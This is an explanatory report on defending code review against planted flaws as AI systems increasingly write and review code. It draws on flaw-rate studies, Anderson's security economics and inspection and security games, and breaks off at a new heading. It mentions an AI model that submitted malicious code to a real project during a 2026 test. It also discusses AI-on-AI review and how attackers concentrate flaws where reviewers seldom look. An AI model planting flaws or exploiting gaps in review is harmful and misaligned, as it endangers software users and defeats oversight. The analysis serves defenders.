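# Attacker concentration and defender coverage when AI reviews AI-written code

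## Code review, planted flaws and AI on both sides

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program before it takes effect. Teams do this mainly to catch bugs and keep the code readable, but it is also a security control, because the reviewer can reject a change that would let an intruder in. For most of the history of code review, people did both the writing and the reviewing. AI systems now do much of each, which is relevant to an old worry in computer security that reviewers have to examine everything, while an attacker needs only one flaw to get past them.

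### How a change gets in

A program's source text, or codebase, usually lives in a repository, a shared store that keeps every past version. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts many repositories. To change the code, an author edits a separate copy and opens a pull request, which is a request to have the change reviewed and merged into the shared version. Automated tests usually run first to check that the program still builds and its existing features still work. One or more reviewers then read the change, leave comments and ask for revisions. Once a reviewer with the authority to approve the change does so, a person or an automated system merges it. Everyone who builds the program after that gets the change, and so does every other program that uses this one as a dependency, meaning outside code, often open source, that a program includes and relies on.

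By default, the reviewer sees only the changed lines and a few unchanged ones around them. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined public GitHub pull requests collected from December 2024 to July 2025. The median human change touched 52 lines, and the median change from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, touched 495, while the whole codebase may run to millions. A reviewer can open the rest of the code and sometimes has to. For example, a new line that passes a user's text to an existing function is safe only if that function checks the text, which the changed lines alone don't show. Some AI reviewers receive just the changed lines, while others can search the whole repository. Old code that nobody is editing never comes up for review again, however good the review of changes is.

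### Accidents and plants

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a weakness in code that lets someone break the program's security. A planted flaw is one that somebody put there on purpose, such as a backdoor.

Suppose a decorator paints a window frame and forgets to fasten the latch. Another decorator leaves a latch unfastened on purpose, planning to come back that night. The householder checking the windows that evening sees the same thing in both cases, and a careful check catches both. The difference matters only if the householder misses the window. The forgotten latch matters if a burglar happens to try it. The second decorator already knows which window is open and chose it, perhaps because it is in a room where the householder seldom goes.

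A code reviewer can't see intent in the code, and a planted flaw may be identical to an accidental one, line for line. But accidental flaws occur wherever people make mistakes, while an attacker chooses where to plant one. Concentration here means the attacker's freedom to put all their effort into one place while the defender must spread effort over many. Because of it, a good record of catching accidental flaws doesn't automatically carry over to planted ones.

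The most obvious attacker to plant a flaw is an outside contributor, since open-source projects accept pull requests from strangers. Outsiders have no standing in the project, so review is most of the defence against them. Someone who hijacks a trusted developer's account is better placed, because the change arrives under a familiar name and the account may have the right to approve other changes. An insider has legitimate access and knows the codebase. The newest kind of attacker is an AI system that acts against its users' wishes. This stopped being purely hypothetical when the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model had submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test in July 2026. The AI case is unusual because the reviewer may be another copy of the same model.

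### Keeping score

Coverage, recall and precision measure how well a reviewer performs. Suppose a team handles 1,000 changes in a month, and 20 of them contain one flaw each. Its reviewer examines 800 changes, which contain 16 of the flaws, and reports 12 of those. The reviewer also files 36 false alarms, which are reports of flaws that don't exist. Coverage is the share of code or code changes that a reviewer examines, here 80%. Recall is the share of flaws in the examined code that the reviewer reports, here 12 out of 16, or 75%. Precision is the share of the reviewer's reports that are correct, here 12 out of 48, or 25%.

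The team catches 12 of the 20 flaws, or 60%. This equals coverage times recall (0.8 × 0.75) only because flaws were equally common in the examined and unexamined changes. If an attacker's change is among the 200 that nobody reads, the team will miss it no matter how high the reviewer's recall is.

The remaining term is the base rate, the share of reviewed changes that contain a planted flaw. Nobody knows this figure, though it is surely tiny. If one change in 100,000 contains a planted flaw, even a reviewer that wrongly flags only 1% of clean changes will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every planted flaw.

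*Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, a summary by software researchers of their own journal paper, describes a test on 48 files containing 56 confirmed flaws. In September 2025, the researchers gave the files to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Each model found between 44 and 46 of the flaws, a recall of about 80%, measured only against flaws that scanning tools and people had already found. The models also produced false positives, reporting several kinds of weakness in a file that held a single harmless line for writing a message to an error log.

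### Who writes and who reviews in late 2026

The biggest change in how AI writes code is the coding agent. Older assistants suggested the next few lines to a person who was typing. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as able to produce a complete pull request from a description of the task.

Coding agents have spread very fast. More than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to the company's own figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026). That was 110 million pull requests in one month. Other counts are lower. Amplifying (2026), which publishes a daily index of coding agents, sampled 1,990 recent public pull requests around the start of December and found a visible agent mark on 17.8%. The two figures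 are probably compatible, since GitHub's activity totals generally include private repositories and GitHub can see more than the marks that agents leave in public. As of the spring, the share was smaller still in the open-source code that other software depends on most. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) tracked a million critical repositories and found that agents co-authored 2% of pull requests in October 2025 and 10% in May 2026.

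Estimates of how much code AI generates inside companies vary widely. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, subject to engineers' approval, while respondents to a survey by Sonar, a code-quality company, put the average at 42% for 2025 (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

The most useful recent source on the reviewing side is a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, which Kerner (2026) reported in November in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*. Of the 377 engineers and engineering leaders surveyed in the United States and Europe, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the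 survey, sells AI code review and so has a commercial interest in the finding that review is the bottleneck.

Still, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) independently supports that part. It uses work records from 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI tools at different times. With agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. Coding productivity rose, but output didn't rise to match.

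In the LeadDev survey, 82% of respondents said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. OpenAI and Anthropic use both AI and human reviewers on their own code. It is less clear how thorough the manual review is. Two thirds of respondents said pull requests had grown in size. About 58% said they understand the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, and another 11% mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. CodeRabbit's chief executive told Kerner that "people skim" when faced with that volume of code.

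When an AI review tool reports a problem, 74% of respondents said a person always or usually checks the report. These checks help catch false alarms, but not flaws the tool missed. Only 22% said their organisations track the defects that escape into production, so most of the organisations probably couldn't estimate their recall.

### How often AI-written code contains flaws

The most discouraging recent figures come from Veracode, which sells code-security tools. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) covers 11 new models on 80 programming tasks. Across the more than 100 models Veracode has tested since the programme began, the average security pass rate is 56%, against 55% in its first report. According to Veracode's announcement, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), the best of the new models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed 68% of the time, and six of the 11 scored between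 50% and 53%. Veracode reports that models passed 83% of the tests for SQL injection, where an outsider's text runs as a database command, but only 15% of those for cross-site scripting, where a web page runs an outsider's script.

Veracode tested models on their own, without an agent, tests or a reviewer, on tasks where security mattered and with prompts that didn't mention it. Its 44% figure is therefore not an estimate of how much AI-written code is insecure overall. The models have also changed since the summer.

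Code from ordinary use looks much better. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* took its flawed files from 2,315 snippets that developers had obtained from ChatGPT in real conversations. That is one confirmed flaw for every 41 snippets, and the paper judged the code about as likely to be vulnerable as code that developers write themselves. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites another count, which found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of Python files on public GitHub that carried an AI attribution.

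Researchers disagree about whether AI-written code is less secure than human code. The largest direct comparison is by Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* They took 787,562 human-written functions (small named units of a program) from open-source projects and had three AI models write each one from scratch, based on its description. They then ran the same security scanner on all the code. The table shows the share of functions with at least one security finding.

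| Language | Human | OpenAI GPT | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

So the models did worse in Python and Java, in one case much worse. In C the shares are close, and the human code had more high-severity findings than any model's code (13,565, against 5,941 for the OpenAI model). But the human functions were much longer, averaging about 26 lines in C against 11 for the models. Per line, the OpenAI model did modestly better than the humans, Qwen did about the same, and DeepSeek did about three times worse. Improta and colleagues suspect that the AI versions are short partly because they leave out things like error handling.

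Kraishan got the opposite result from pull requests in real projects. Suspicious security patterns appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. The agents' rates ranged from 1.6% for Cursor to 9.5% for Claude Code, though Claude Code's pull requests were also far bigger. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) found that 98.5% of agent pull requests that passed without discussion caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities.

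These results conflict less than they seem to. Improta and colleagues asked models to write isolated functions, regardless of whether anyone would have given a model that job. Kraishan counted work that people had chosen to give to an agent and then submit, and those jobs were presumably easier. Both studies relied on automated pattern-matching, which can't confirm that a flaw is real, and mostly covered models that are now old. When Improta and colleagues tried a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 of their hardest tasks, about a third of its answers still triggered a security finding.

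An agent's flaw rate also depends partly on the codebase it works in. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave five recent agents the same C and C++ tasks in two versions of each project. Similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one version and had a flaw in the other. They tested the agents' code by running an input known to trigger that flaw, which is a firmer test than matching a scanner's pattern. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working code without the flaw 91% of the time in the secure version and 42% in the insecure one. Across the five agents, the average gap was 35 percentage points. This gap matters more than the absolute rates, which are a poor guide to everyday work because there were only 20 pairs of tasks, all at places in the code with a known history of trouble.

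Sun and colleagues also asked agents to review their own flawed code for bugs. The agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time, which is decent but leaves about three in ten unnoticed. Among LeadDev's respondents, 47% say their organisations rely on roughly this arrangement.

This evidence doesn't support a general claim that AI-written code is less secure than human-written code, or that it is just as secure. The volume of code may matter more than which is safer. GitHub users merged an average of 3.5 million pull requests a day in the year to September, according to company figures reported by EconoTimes. Even if the rate of accidental flaws stays the same, more code will contain more flaws, and people won't have more time to review it.

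Whatever the average rate, though, an attacker needs only one change to get through review and stay unnoticed long enough to be useful. Defenders have more chances to catch it than people have long feared, since review is only the first, but they have far more code to check. When does an attacker who needs only one flaw have the advantage over defenders who must check everything?

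## Why finding one flaw is easier than finding them all

Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist who helped found security economics, gave the best-known explanation in 2001. The attacker has the advantage when a program contains many flaws that are each hard to find, because the attacker can use any flaw, while the defender has to find the particular one that the attacker found.

### A million bugs

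In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson imagines a large program, like Windows 2000, with 1,000,000 bugs, each of which would take a tester an average of 1,000,000,000 hours to find. The attacker has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. The defender works for an army and has the full source code, dozens of PhDs, help from allied governments, and 10,000,000 hours of testing a year. We assume for now that an attacker could use any of the bugs to break in.

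If people test at random, the chance that a given bug has turned up after T hours is

1 − exp(−T/M)

where M is the average time it takes to find that bug, and exp(−T/M) is the chance that it is still hidden. When T is much smaller than M, as it is here, the answer is almost exactly T divided by M.

If a program has a million bugs and an attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of finding each one in a year, the attacker finds one bug a year on average. A defender with a 1% chance of finding each bug finds about 10,000 a year. The defender finds 10,000 times as many bugs as the attacker but still has only a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug.

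More bugs help only the attacker. If the program had twice as many, the attacker would find two a year, but the defender would still have a 1% chance of having found any particular bug.

Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and a 10% chance, both ten times too high for these inputs. In the second edition of his textbook *Security Engineering* (2008), in the chapter "System Evaluation and Assurance", he kept the inputs and corrected the results. In the third edition (2020), in the chapter "Assurance and Sustainability", he instead gave both sides ten times as many hours, so the original results fit.

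| Version | Attacker's hours a year | Defender's hours a year | Anderson's result | Result from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 100,000 bugs, 10% | 9,950 bugs, 1.0% |
| 2008 | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000 bugs, 1% | 9,950 bugs, 1.0% |
| 2020 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 100,000 bugs, 10% | 95,163 bugs, 9.5% |

Correcting the 2001 paper's figures makes its argument stronger. In that paper, the defender finds the attacker's bug after ten years, but the actual chance of finding it by then is only 9.5%, and an even chance would take 69 years. In Anderson's 2008 version, the defending army drafts 50,000 computer science graduates and does ten times as much testing. After ten years it has a 63% chance of having found the bug, but by then the attacker has found about nine more. In the 2020 version, the attacker finds ten bugs in the first year, and the chance that the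 defender has found all ten is about one in 16 billion.

Fixing bugs hardly slows this attacker either. If the defender in the original example repairs all 10,000 bugs from the first year, the attacker's average wait for the next one rises from 1,000 hours to 1,010. Security researcher Eric Rescorla argued on similar grounds that frequent disclosure and patching were an unnecessary expense, unless other people were likely to find the same flaws. Anderson recounts the dispute in the *Economics* chapter of the 2020 edition, along with some evidence against Rescorla. In 2006, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found that the rate at which people disclosed new flaws in the core of the OpenBSD operating system had fallen over six years. So the supply of flaws in a real program can shrink, at least if its developers make security a priority.

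### Do different people find different flaws?

The argument depends on Anderson's premise that "different testers find different bugs". If everyone found the same bugs in the same order, the defender would always be ahead, because it has 10,000 times as many hours as the attacker. Two studies from 2017 measured how often independent searchers find the same flaw.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report for the research organisation RAND, studied 207 exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. A private group had collected them between 2002 and 2016, nearly all from flaws it had found itself. After a year, outsiders had discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stock. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before its flaw became public. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

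In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all of them serious, that people had reported to developers. They found that 12.7% had at least two independent reporters. The rate was 21.9% for Android, 14.0% for the Firefox browser and 10.8% for Chrome. For OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, it was 3.5%, but that was only two flaws out of 57.

Allowing for time widens the gap between the two studies rather than explaining it. A flaw is more likely to turn up the longer people look, and the RAND rate rose from 0.87% after 90 days to 40% after 14 years, as the news site CyberScoop reported. Herr and colleagues could count a second report only if it came in before the flaw became public. In Chrome, 6.9% of flaws had a second reporter within a month, about eight times the RAND rate for a period three times as long.

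The better explanation is probably that the studies looked at different kinds of flaws. Those in *Taking Stock* came from popular products that many people search, often with similar tools, and Google's own automated testing system could count as one of the two finders. The RAND flaws came from a professional team that kept the ones it could turn into working exploits, and those are probably harder to find. Bugcrowd, which runs bug-reward programmes, gave Herr and colleagues figures that fit this explanation. Its most severe flaws, the ones an attacker would most like to have, had a second finder 16.9% of the time, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% for the next two grades.

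Both studies probably miss many cases in which different searchers found the same flaw. Neither could count finds that were kept secret, as a criminal's or an intelligence agency's would be. Records of public finds are also incomplete. For example, two teams found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them.

The RAND figure of 5.7% is also lower than the average lifespan in the same report implies. If exploits last 6.9 years on average and the risk of discovery is steady, outsiders should find about 13% of them a year. Ablon and Bogart based the lifespan on only 127 of the exploits, which may explain some of the difference.

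Real flaws vary in how hard they are to find, although Anderson's example treats them all as equally hard. If Chrome's flaws were equally hard to find, and people had the same time to find each one, about 6% of the flaws reported by a second person would also have been reported by a third. The actual share was about 20%. Some flaws are shallow enough that several people find them within weeks, while others stay hidden for years. An attacker who relies on a shallow flaw can expect to lose the use of it fairly soon.

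Still, the evidence mostly supports the premise. Even at the highest of these rates, RAND's 40% after 14 years, most flaws had only one known finder. Ablon, Herr and colleagues noted in conference slides from the same year, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, that low overlap could mean either that flaws are plentiful or that they are hard to find. If they are plentiful, disclosing one protects users only modestly.

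These figures describe people and tools from 2017 or earlier. AI systems now search for flaws too, and if attackers and defenders use the same few models, they will presumably find more of the same flaws. That would help whichever side searches first.

### Open and closed source

People have long argued about whether open source programs, whose code anyone can read, are safer than closed ones, since published code is easier for both attackers and defenders to study. In 2002 Anderson proved that, under ideal assumptions, opening the source helps both sides equally, a result he explains in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*.

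The proof concerns large programs whose bugs vary widely in how hard they are to find. Testers find the easy ones first, so the remaining bugs get progressively harder to find. After t hours of testing and fixing, the chance of finding a bug in the next hour is roughly K/t, where K depends on how good the code was to begin with. This matches a rule of thumb among engineers of safety-critical systems that a system meant to run for a million hours between failures needs at least a million hours of testing.

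Suppose hiding the source makes every bug λ times harder to find. If defenders tested with the source and only the attacker works without it, the attacker's chance per hour falls from K/t to K/(λt), so secrecy helps. But if the defenders also tested without the source, their t hours found only what t/λ hours with it would have, and more bugs remain. The attacker's chance is then K divided by λ × t/λ, which is K/t again. With λ = 5, the attacker needs five times as long to find a given bug, but enough extra bugs remain to make up for it.

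Defenders can lack the source of their own program because, according to Anderson, outsiders do most of the testing. A company might have dozens of employees test with the source for months, then give an early release to tens of thousands of volunteers, who test without the source but soon put in far more hours in total.

The result assumes that there are enough bugs for averages to be reliable, that the bugs are independent, that testers find them at random and that developers fix them at once. It also depends on the wide spread of difficulty. In the million-bug example, every bug is equally hard to find, so the λs don't cancel. Hiding the source from both sides, again with λ at 5, would leave the attacker finding only one bug every five years. The defender would lose four fifths of the benefit of testing, but that loss hardly matters when a year's testing removes only 1% of the bugs.

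Anderson lists many other ways real software departs from the ideal. When a researcher publishes a new kind of attack, anyone can quickly check open code for it, so a lot depends on how fast developers fix the flaw and users install the fix. One study of IBM's mainframe software found that the company fixed bugs the eighth time someone reported them. People who really want to break a system also tend to find more flaws than evaluators the vendor pays.

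Concentration could also break the equality. Volunteers mostly fix what annoys them, so they may give a dull component, such as smartcard reader code, far less attention than a hostile government could. Anderson wasn't convinced that this matters much. He pointed out that if flaws are scattered at random, an attacker gains nothing by studying one part of the program rather than another. He thought attackers gained more from the number of obscure bugs.

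Ablon and Bogart found that exploits for open and closed code survived almost equally long, although they had so few exploits that they could easily have missed a real difference. But the *Economics* chapter cites a 2010 finding by Sam Ransbotham that attackers turn flaws into exploits faster when the software is open source. Neither finding shows that the theorem holds for real software, but they suggest that the choice between open and closed matters less than either camp has claimed.

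### When the attacker plants the flaw

Someone who plants a flaw doesn't have to search for one. In the million-bug example, the attacker no longer needs the 1,000 hours of testing, and the number of other bugs in the program no longer matters. In *Economics*, Anderson mentions a 2012 case in which a volunteer deliberately contributed vulnerable code to WebKit, an open-source component of mobile browsers. Anderson assumed the volunteer hoped to make a six-figure sum from it.

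Planting a flaw makes most sense against code that is already hard to break. An attacker who can find a usable accidental flaw in 1,000 hours has little reason to risk submitting a deliberate one. If defenders reduce the number of accidental flaws, planting becomes more attractive by comparison.

The defender's position changes as well, and in one respect it gets much better. A flaw that arrives in a pull request has to pass a reviewer, and the chance that the reviewer catches it is

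coverage × recall

For a single flaw, coverage is the chance that the reviewer examines the change that contains it, and recall is the chance that the reviewer then reports it. If coverage is 90% and recall is 80%, the defender has a 72% chance of catching the flaw, which leaves the attacker a 28% chance of getting it through.

A 72% chance of catching a flaw is far better than the 1% in Anderson's example. The reviewer has only a few dozen or a few hundred changed lines to read, instead of a whole program, and reads them before they can do any harm. The attacker also has to act where the project can see. After a failed attempt, the attacker can lose an account and make everyone more suspicious, whereas searching for flaws in private takes only time. Without those consequences, the attacker could try again, and would have a 48% chance of getting at least one of two flaws past the same reviewer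 if the attempts were independent.

But a team can't use its average coverage and recall, because an attacker can choose a part of the code that reviewers seldom examine, or a kind of flaw that they seldom notice. The team needs the coverage and recall for the attacker's choice, which may be much lower. Anderson's reply about concentration doesn't apply here for the same reason. It relied on flaws being scattered at random, but an attacker chooses where to plant them.

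If the reviewer misses the flaw, it becomes one more bug in the program, and the defender is back to searching. The chance that it survives both the review and T hours of later searching is

(1 − coverage × recall) × exp(−T/M)

With Anderson's original figures for searching, a year of it lowers the attacker's chance only from 28% to 27.7%, so nearly all of the protection comes from the review. Searching would contribute more if the defender's testing hours came close to M. When the two are equal, the attacker's chance falls from 28% to about 10%. AI tools that search whole codebases may be able to bring M down that far for some kinds of flaw.

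### Anderson's three ways out

In 2001 Anderson suggested three ways in which a defender might escape what he called a statistical trap.

If only 1% of the million bugs affect security, the attacker needs 100,000 hours to find a useful one. Anderson pictured the attacker recruiting 100 volunteers to do this. Needing that many hours is an obstacle for a lone attacker, but the total is still only a hundredth of the defender's yearly effort, and the defender still has only a 1% chance of having found that same flaw. The rarity of useful bugs doesn't protect the defender against planted flaws, since nobody would bother to plant one that didn't matter.

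A single fix may also remove many flaws at once. Anderson's example was the stack overflow, in which a program writes more data into a region of memory than the region can hold. If half of the critical flaws were stack overflows, a better compiler (the tool that turns source code into a runnable program) might remove them all, and the attacker's search would take twice as long. Such a fix works equally well on planted flaws of the same kind. In the later editions Anderson supposed that stack overflows made up 90% of the flaws, but he added that the industry had spent years fixing them without fully succeeding, and that new kinds of flaw kept appearing.

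The third way out is to make the security-critical part of the system so small that defenders can find all of its bugs. This is the most promising of the three against planted flaws, because reviewers can carefully read every change to a small piece of code. In 2001 Anderson doubted that the big software companies would do it, since it would make work harder for the developers who write applications for their systems. By 2008 he was calling simplicity the key to escaping the trap. In *Assurance and Sustainability* he added the more modern approach of watching for what attackers break and repairing it quickly. Defenders who take this approach accept that attackers will sometimes get in, but they try to limit how long a flaw stays useful.

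## Game models of where to attack and where to look

In Anderson's example, everyone searches at random. Real attackers and defenders choose where to put their effort, and each side's best choice depends on what the other does. Game theory studies such choices mathematically. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) traces its use on inspections to the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned studies of how to verify treaties. A team that can't review all its code has much the same problem as a treaty inspector.

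### The weakest link

Everyone sometimes gets only as much protection as the smallest individual contribution provides, which Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, called the weakest-link rule. For example, when ten people each sandbag a separate stretch of a flood wall, the water comes in at the lowest stretch, whereas if they all pile sandbags in one place, protection depends on the total.

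*System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) applied the rule to teams of programmers and system administrators, each of whom weighs the cost of their own effort against what a working system is worth to them. Suppose a bank's program relies on a small library that a volunteer maintains. The chance that the system fails is exp(−x), where x is the smaller of the bank's effort and the volunteer's. A unit of effort costs either of them 1, and a working system is worth 20 to the bank and 2 to the volunteer.

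The bank and the volunteer each want to stop once a little more effort would cost more than it brings in. With this formula, that happens when the chance of failure has fallen to cost divided by value, which is 5% for the bank and 50% for the volunteer. The system ends up with a 50% chance of failure because the bank gains nothing by working harder on its own code than the volunteer does on the library. If each considered their combined costs and benefits, they would aim for about 9%.

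Under the weakest-link rule, the shortfall comes from differences in what people have at stake, not from the volunteer free riding on the bank. If everyone had the same costs and benefits, they could settle on the right level of effort without outside pressure. If efforts added up instead, the volunteer would free ride. The bank would do all the work, and the chance of failure would be 5%. Hirshleifer likewise found that groups fall less far short under the weakest-link rule than when contributions add up.

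Members of a large group rarely all have the same costs. Varian showed that when costs differ, a weakest-link system gets less reliable as more people join, because the person with the highest costs determines the reliability of the whole system. A program with hundreds of dependencies is in roughly this position, though its owner could pay for work on the neglected ones, an option Varian's model leaves out. Varian instead proposed a legal standard of care, with anyone who falls below it liable for the damage.

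Newer work gives some support for minimum standards. In *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025) simulated 5,000 companies facing 50 ransomware groups. Companies did better when all of them had to spend at least 2% of their resources on security than when each made the best choice for itself. Hastings and Sethumadhavan take this as evidence that security is a weakest-link game. The evidence for that is weaker than they suggest, because people in Varian's model also spend too little when security depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. The simulation does suggest that companies spend too little on security when each decides separately, whatever the reason.

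### One attack, many targets

*The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) models the attacker's side as well. In the simplest version, the attacker needs to win only one target, while the defender needs to hold them all. Both sides choose at the same time how much effort to put into each target, and whoever puts in more wins it. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side would gain by switching alone. In every equilibrium of this game, the attacker strikes at most one target, picked at random, while the defender has to spread its effort across all of them.

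The result depends on the ratio of the defender's stake to the attacker's, divided by the number of targets. Suppose keeping the system safe is worth ten times as much to the defender as breaking in is worth to the attacker. With five targets, the attacker attacks half the time and succeeds in half of those attacks, so the chance of a break-in is 25%. With 20 targets and the same stakes, the attacker always attacks and succeeds 75% of the time.

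In the 20-target case, the defender's best strategy includes spending nothing half the time. In *Asymmetric Conflict*, Clark and Konrad (2007) used a different model and also found that defenders sometimes surrender without a fight. In their model, a defender with enough fronts to hold has an expected payoff of zero, even if it has an advantage on each front.

These models are pessimistic. They make the crude assumption that whoever devotes more resources to a target always wins it, and one careful reviewer can sometimes protect several parts of a program at once. Still, they quantify attacker concentration and suggest that adding code can hurt the defender even if the new code is no worse than the old.

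### Waiting to see what gets attacked

Defenders often don't know which of their defenses is weakest. When British banks introduced chip cards and PINs, they correctly expected less fraud in shops but didn't foresee how fast criminals would move to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without presenting the card. Böhme and Moore (2010) use this example to introduce their model, the iterated weakest link. In each round, the defender decides which of 25 threats to guard against, and the attacker then uses the cheapest attack still open, if it is profitable.

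The defender can only estimate what each attack would cost, while the attacker knows the true cost. The table compares a defender who can invest only once with one who can add defences after seeing what the attacker does. A higher uncertainty level means the defender's estimates may be further off.

| Uncertainty | Single chance: defences | Rounds with an attack | Can add later: defences at the start | Rounds with an attack |
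|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At a moderate level of uncertainty, a defender who can wait buys fewer defences and suffers more attacks than one with only one chance to buy them. But it earns a 52.8% return on its security spending instead of 31.2%, because it learns from the attacks where to spend. At high levels of uncertainty, the defender with only one chance gives up, since it has little idea which defences would be useful. So a company that leaves some known weaknesses alone until someone exploits them may be acting sensibly.

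Waiting works in the model because an attack costs the defender only $25,000, on an asset worth $1 million, and because the defender always notices it. A planted flaw may go unnoticed for years, during which the defender learns nothing from it. Böhme and Moore also count only the defender's own losses. A flaw in a widely used library can harm its users far more than its maintainers, so waiting may be rational for the maintainers but bad for everyone else.

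Defenders can also reduce their uncertainty before anyone attacks. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to security work during development, which it treats as a way to learn about a program's flaws and make attacks more expensive. Code review is a good example of such work.

### Inspectors who can't check everything

An inspection game has an inspector with limited resources and someone who may be tempted to break the rules. One of Avenhaus's examples is ticket checks on public transport in Munich. A passenger who never pays saves the fare but risks the fine, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of a check reaches the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, the operator needs to check one passenger in 20.

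Munich's figures roughly fitted this formula, yet in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus attributed this partly to the checks not being really random, since regular fare dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors.

For more serious violations, Avenhaus allows for inspections that sometimes miss. If a violator gains G by succeeding and loses L when the inspector catches them, breaking the rules doesn't pay as long as the chance of detection is above

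G / (G + L)

By this formula, the 72% chance of detection in the earlier review example deters only attackers who stand to gain less than about 2.6 times what they would lose if caught. An employee risks a job and possibly prosecution, so a 72% chance may well be enough. A stranger with a throwaway account has little to lose, and even a 95% chance might not deter them.

Inspectors also have to decide when to use a limited budget. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models a violator who can count the inspections so far and so knows when none are left. Suppose a team can afford one deep audit in five weeks, and the penalty for a caught violation equals the gain from a successful one. The team should audit in the first week with probability 1/6. If it hasn't yet used the audit, the probability rises to 1/5 in the second week, 1/4 in the third and 1/3 in the fourth, and the team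 always audits in the fifth. If the inspector can publicly commit to such a schedule, the violator complies as long as an inspection remains. If a team uses up its audits at the start of the month, an attacker who is watching knows there will be no more audits that month.

### Unpredictable checks, weighted by value

In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a strategy first and the other responds to it. A defender who moves first can commit to a set of odds, so an attacker who studies the plan knows how likely each check is but not which checks will happen on a given day. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) explains that a defender does at least as well by committing first as in any equilibrium where both sides choose at once, because it could always commit to its strategy from that equilibrium.

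To see what difference the odds make, suppose a program has four modules. To an attacker, a planted flaw would be worth 6 in the payments module, 4 in login, 3 in file storage and 2 in the help pages. Each week the team can thoroughly audit the changes to one module. For now, assume an audit catches any flaw, which leaves the attacker with nothing.

| Audit policy | Attacker's best target | Attacker's expected gain |
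|---|---|---|
| Fixed rotation that the attacker knows | Payments, in a week when it isn't due | 6.0 |
| Random, all four equally likely | Payments | 4.5 |
| Payments every week | Login | 4.0 |
| Random, in proportion to value | Payments | 3.6 |
| Random: payments 5/9, login 3/9, storage 1/9 | Any of those three | 2.7 |

The fixed rotation does worst, even though it covers every module. The best policy makes the three most valuable modules equally attractive to the attacker, with an expected gain of about 2.7 from each (6 × 4/9, 4 × 6/9 and 3 × 8/9). It never audits the help pages, because a flaw there is worth only 2, less than the attacker can expect from any of those three.

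If an audit catches only half of the flaws, the best policy changes to auditing payments 80% of the time and login 20%, and the attacker's expected payoff is 3.6. So a team with a weaker reviewer should concentrate its audits on fewer modules.

In practice most changes get at least an ordinary review, so a lottery like this would decide which ones get a deeper look. The team would have to make the draw after the author submits the change. Otherwise the author could hold the change until a week when it would escape the deeper look. The team would also need to know what each module is worth to an attacker. The help pages are a low-value target only if an attacker can't use a flaw there to reach the payments module, and that depends on how well the program isolates its parts.

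Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a system of this kind, called ARMOR, since 2007. It randomises checkpoints and dog patrols, using values that its designers worked out with airport safety experts. *AI for Social Impact* (2020), a review by researchers who worked on ARMOR, reports that police seized significantly more guns and drugs after the system was introduced. This is encouraging, but it is little evidence about terrorism, which the patrols were meant to prevent, and attacks are too rare to measure the effect directly. Random audits of code are hard to test for the same reason, because planted flaws are also rare.

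Defenders often don't know whether the attacker is watching. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that in simple settings like the airport's, the best plan against an attacker who can see the odds is also a best response to one who can't. This often isn't true when the attacker can hit several targets at once, as someone could by using AI agents to submit changes to many modules.

### How long it takes to find everything

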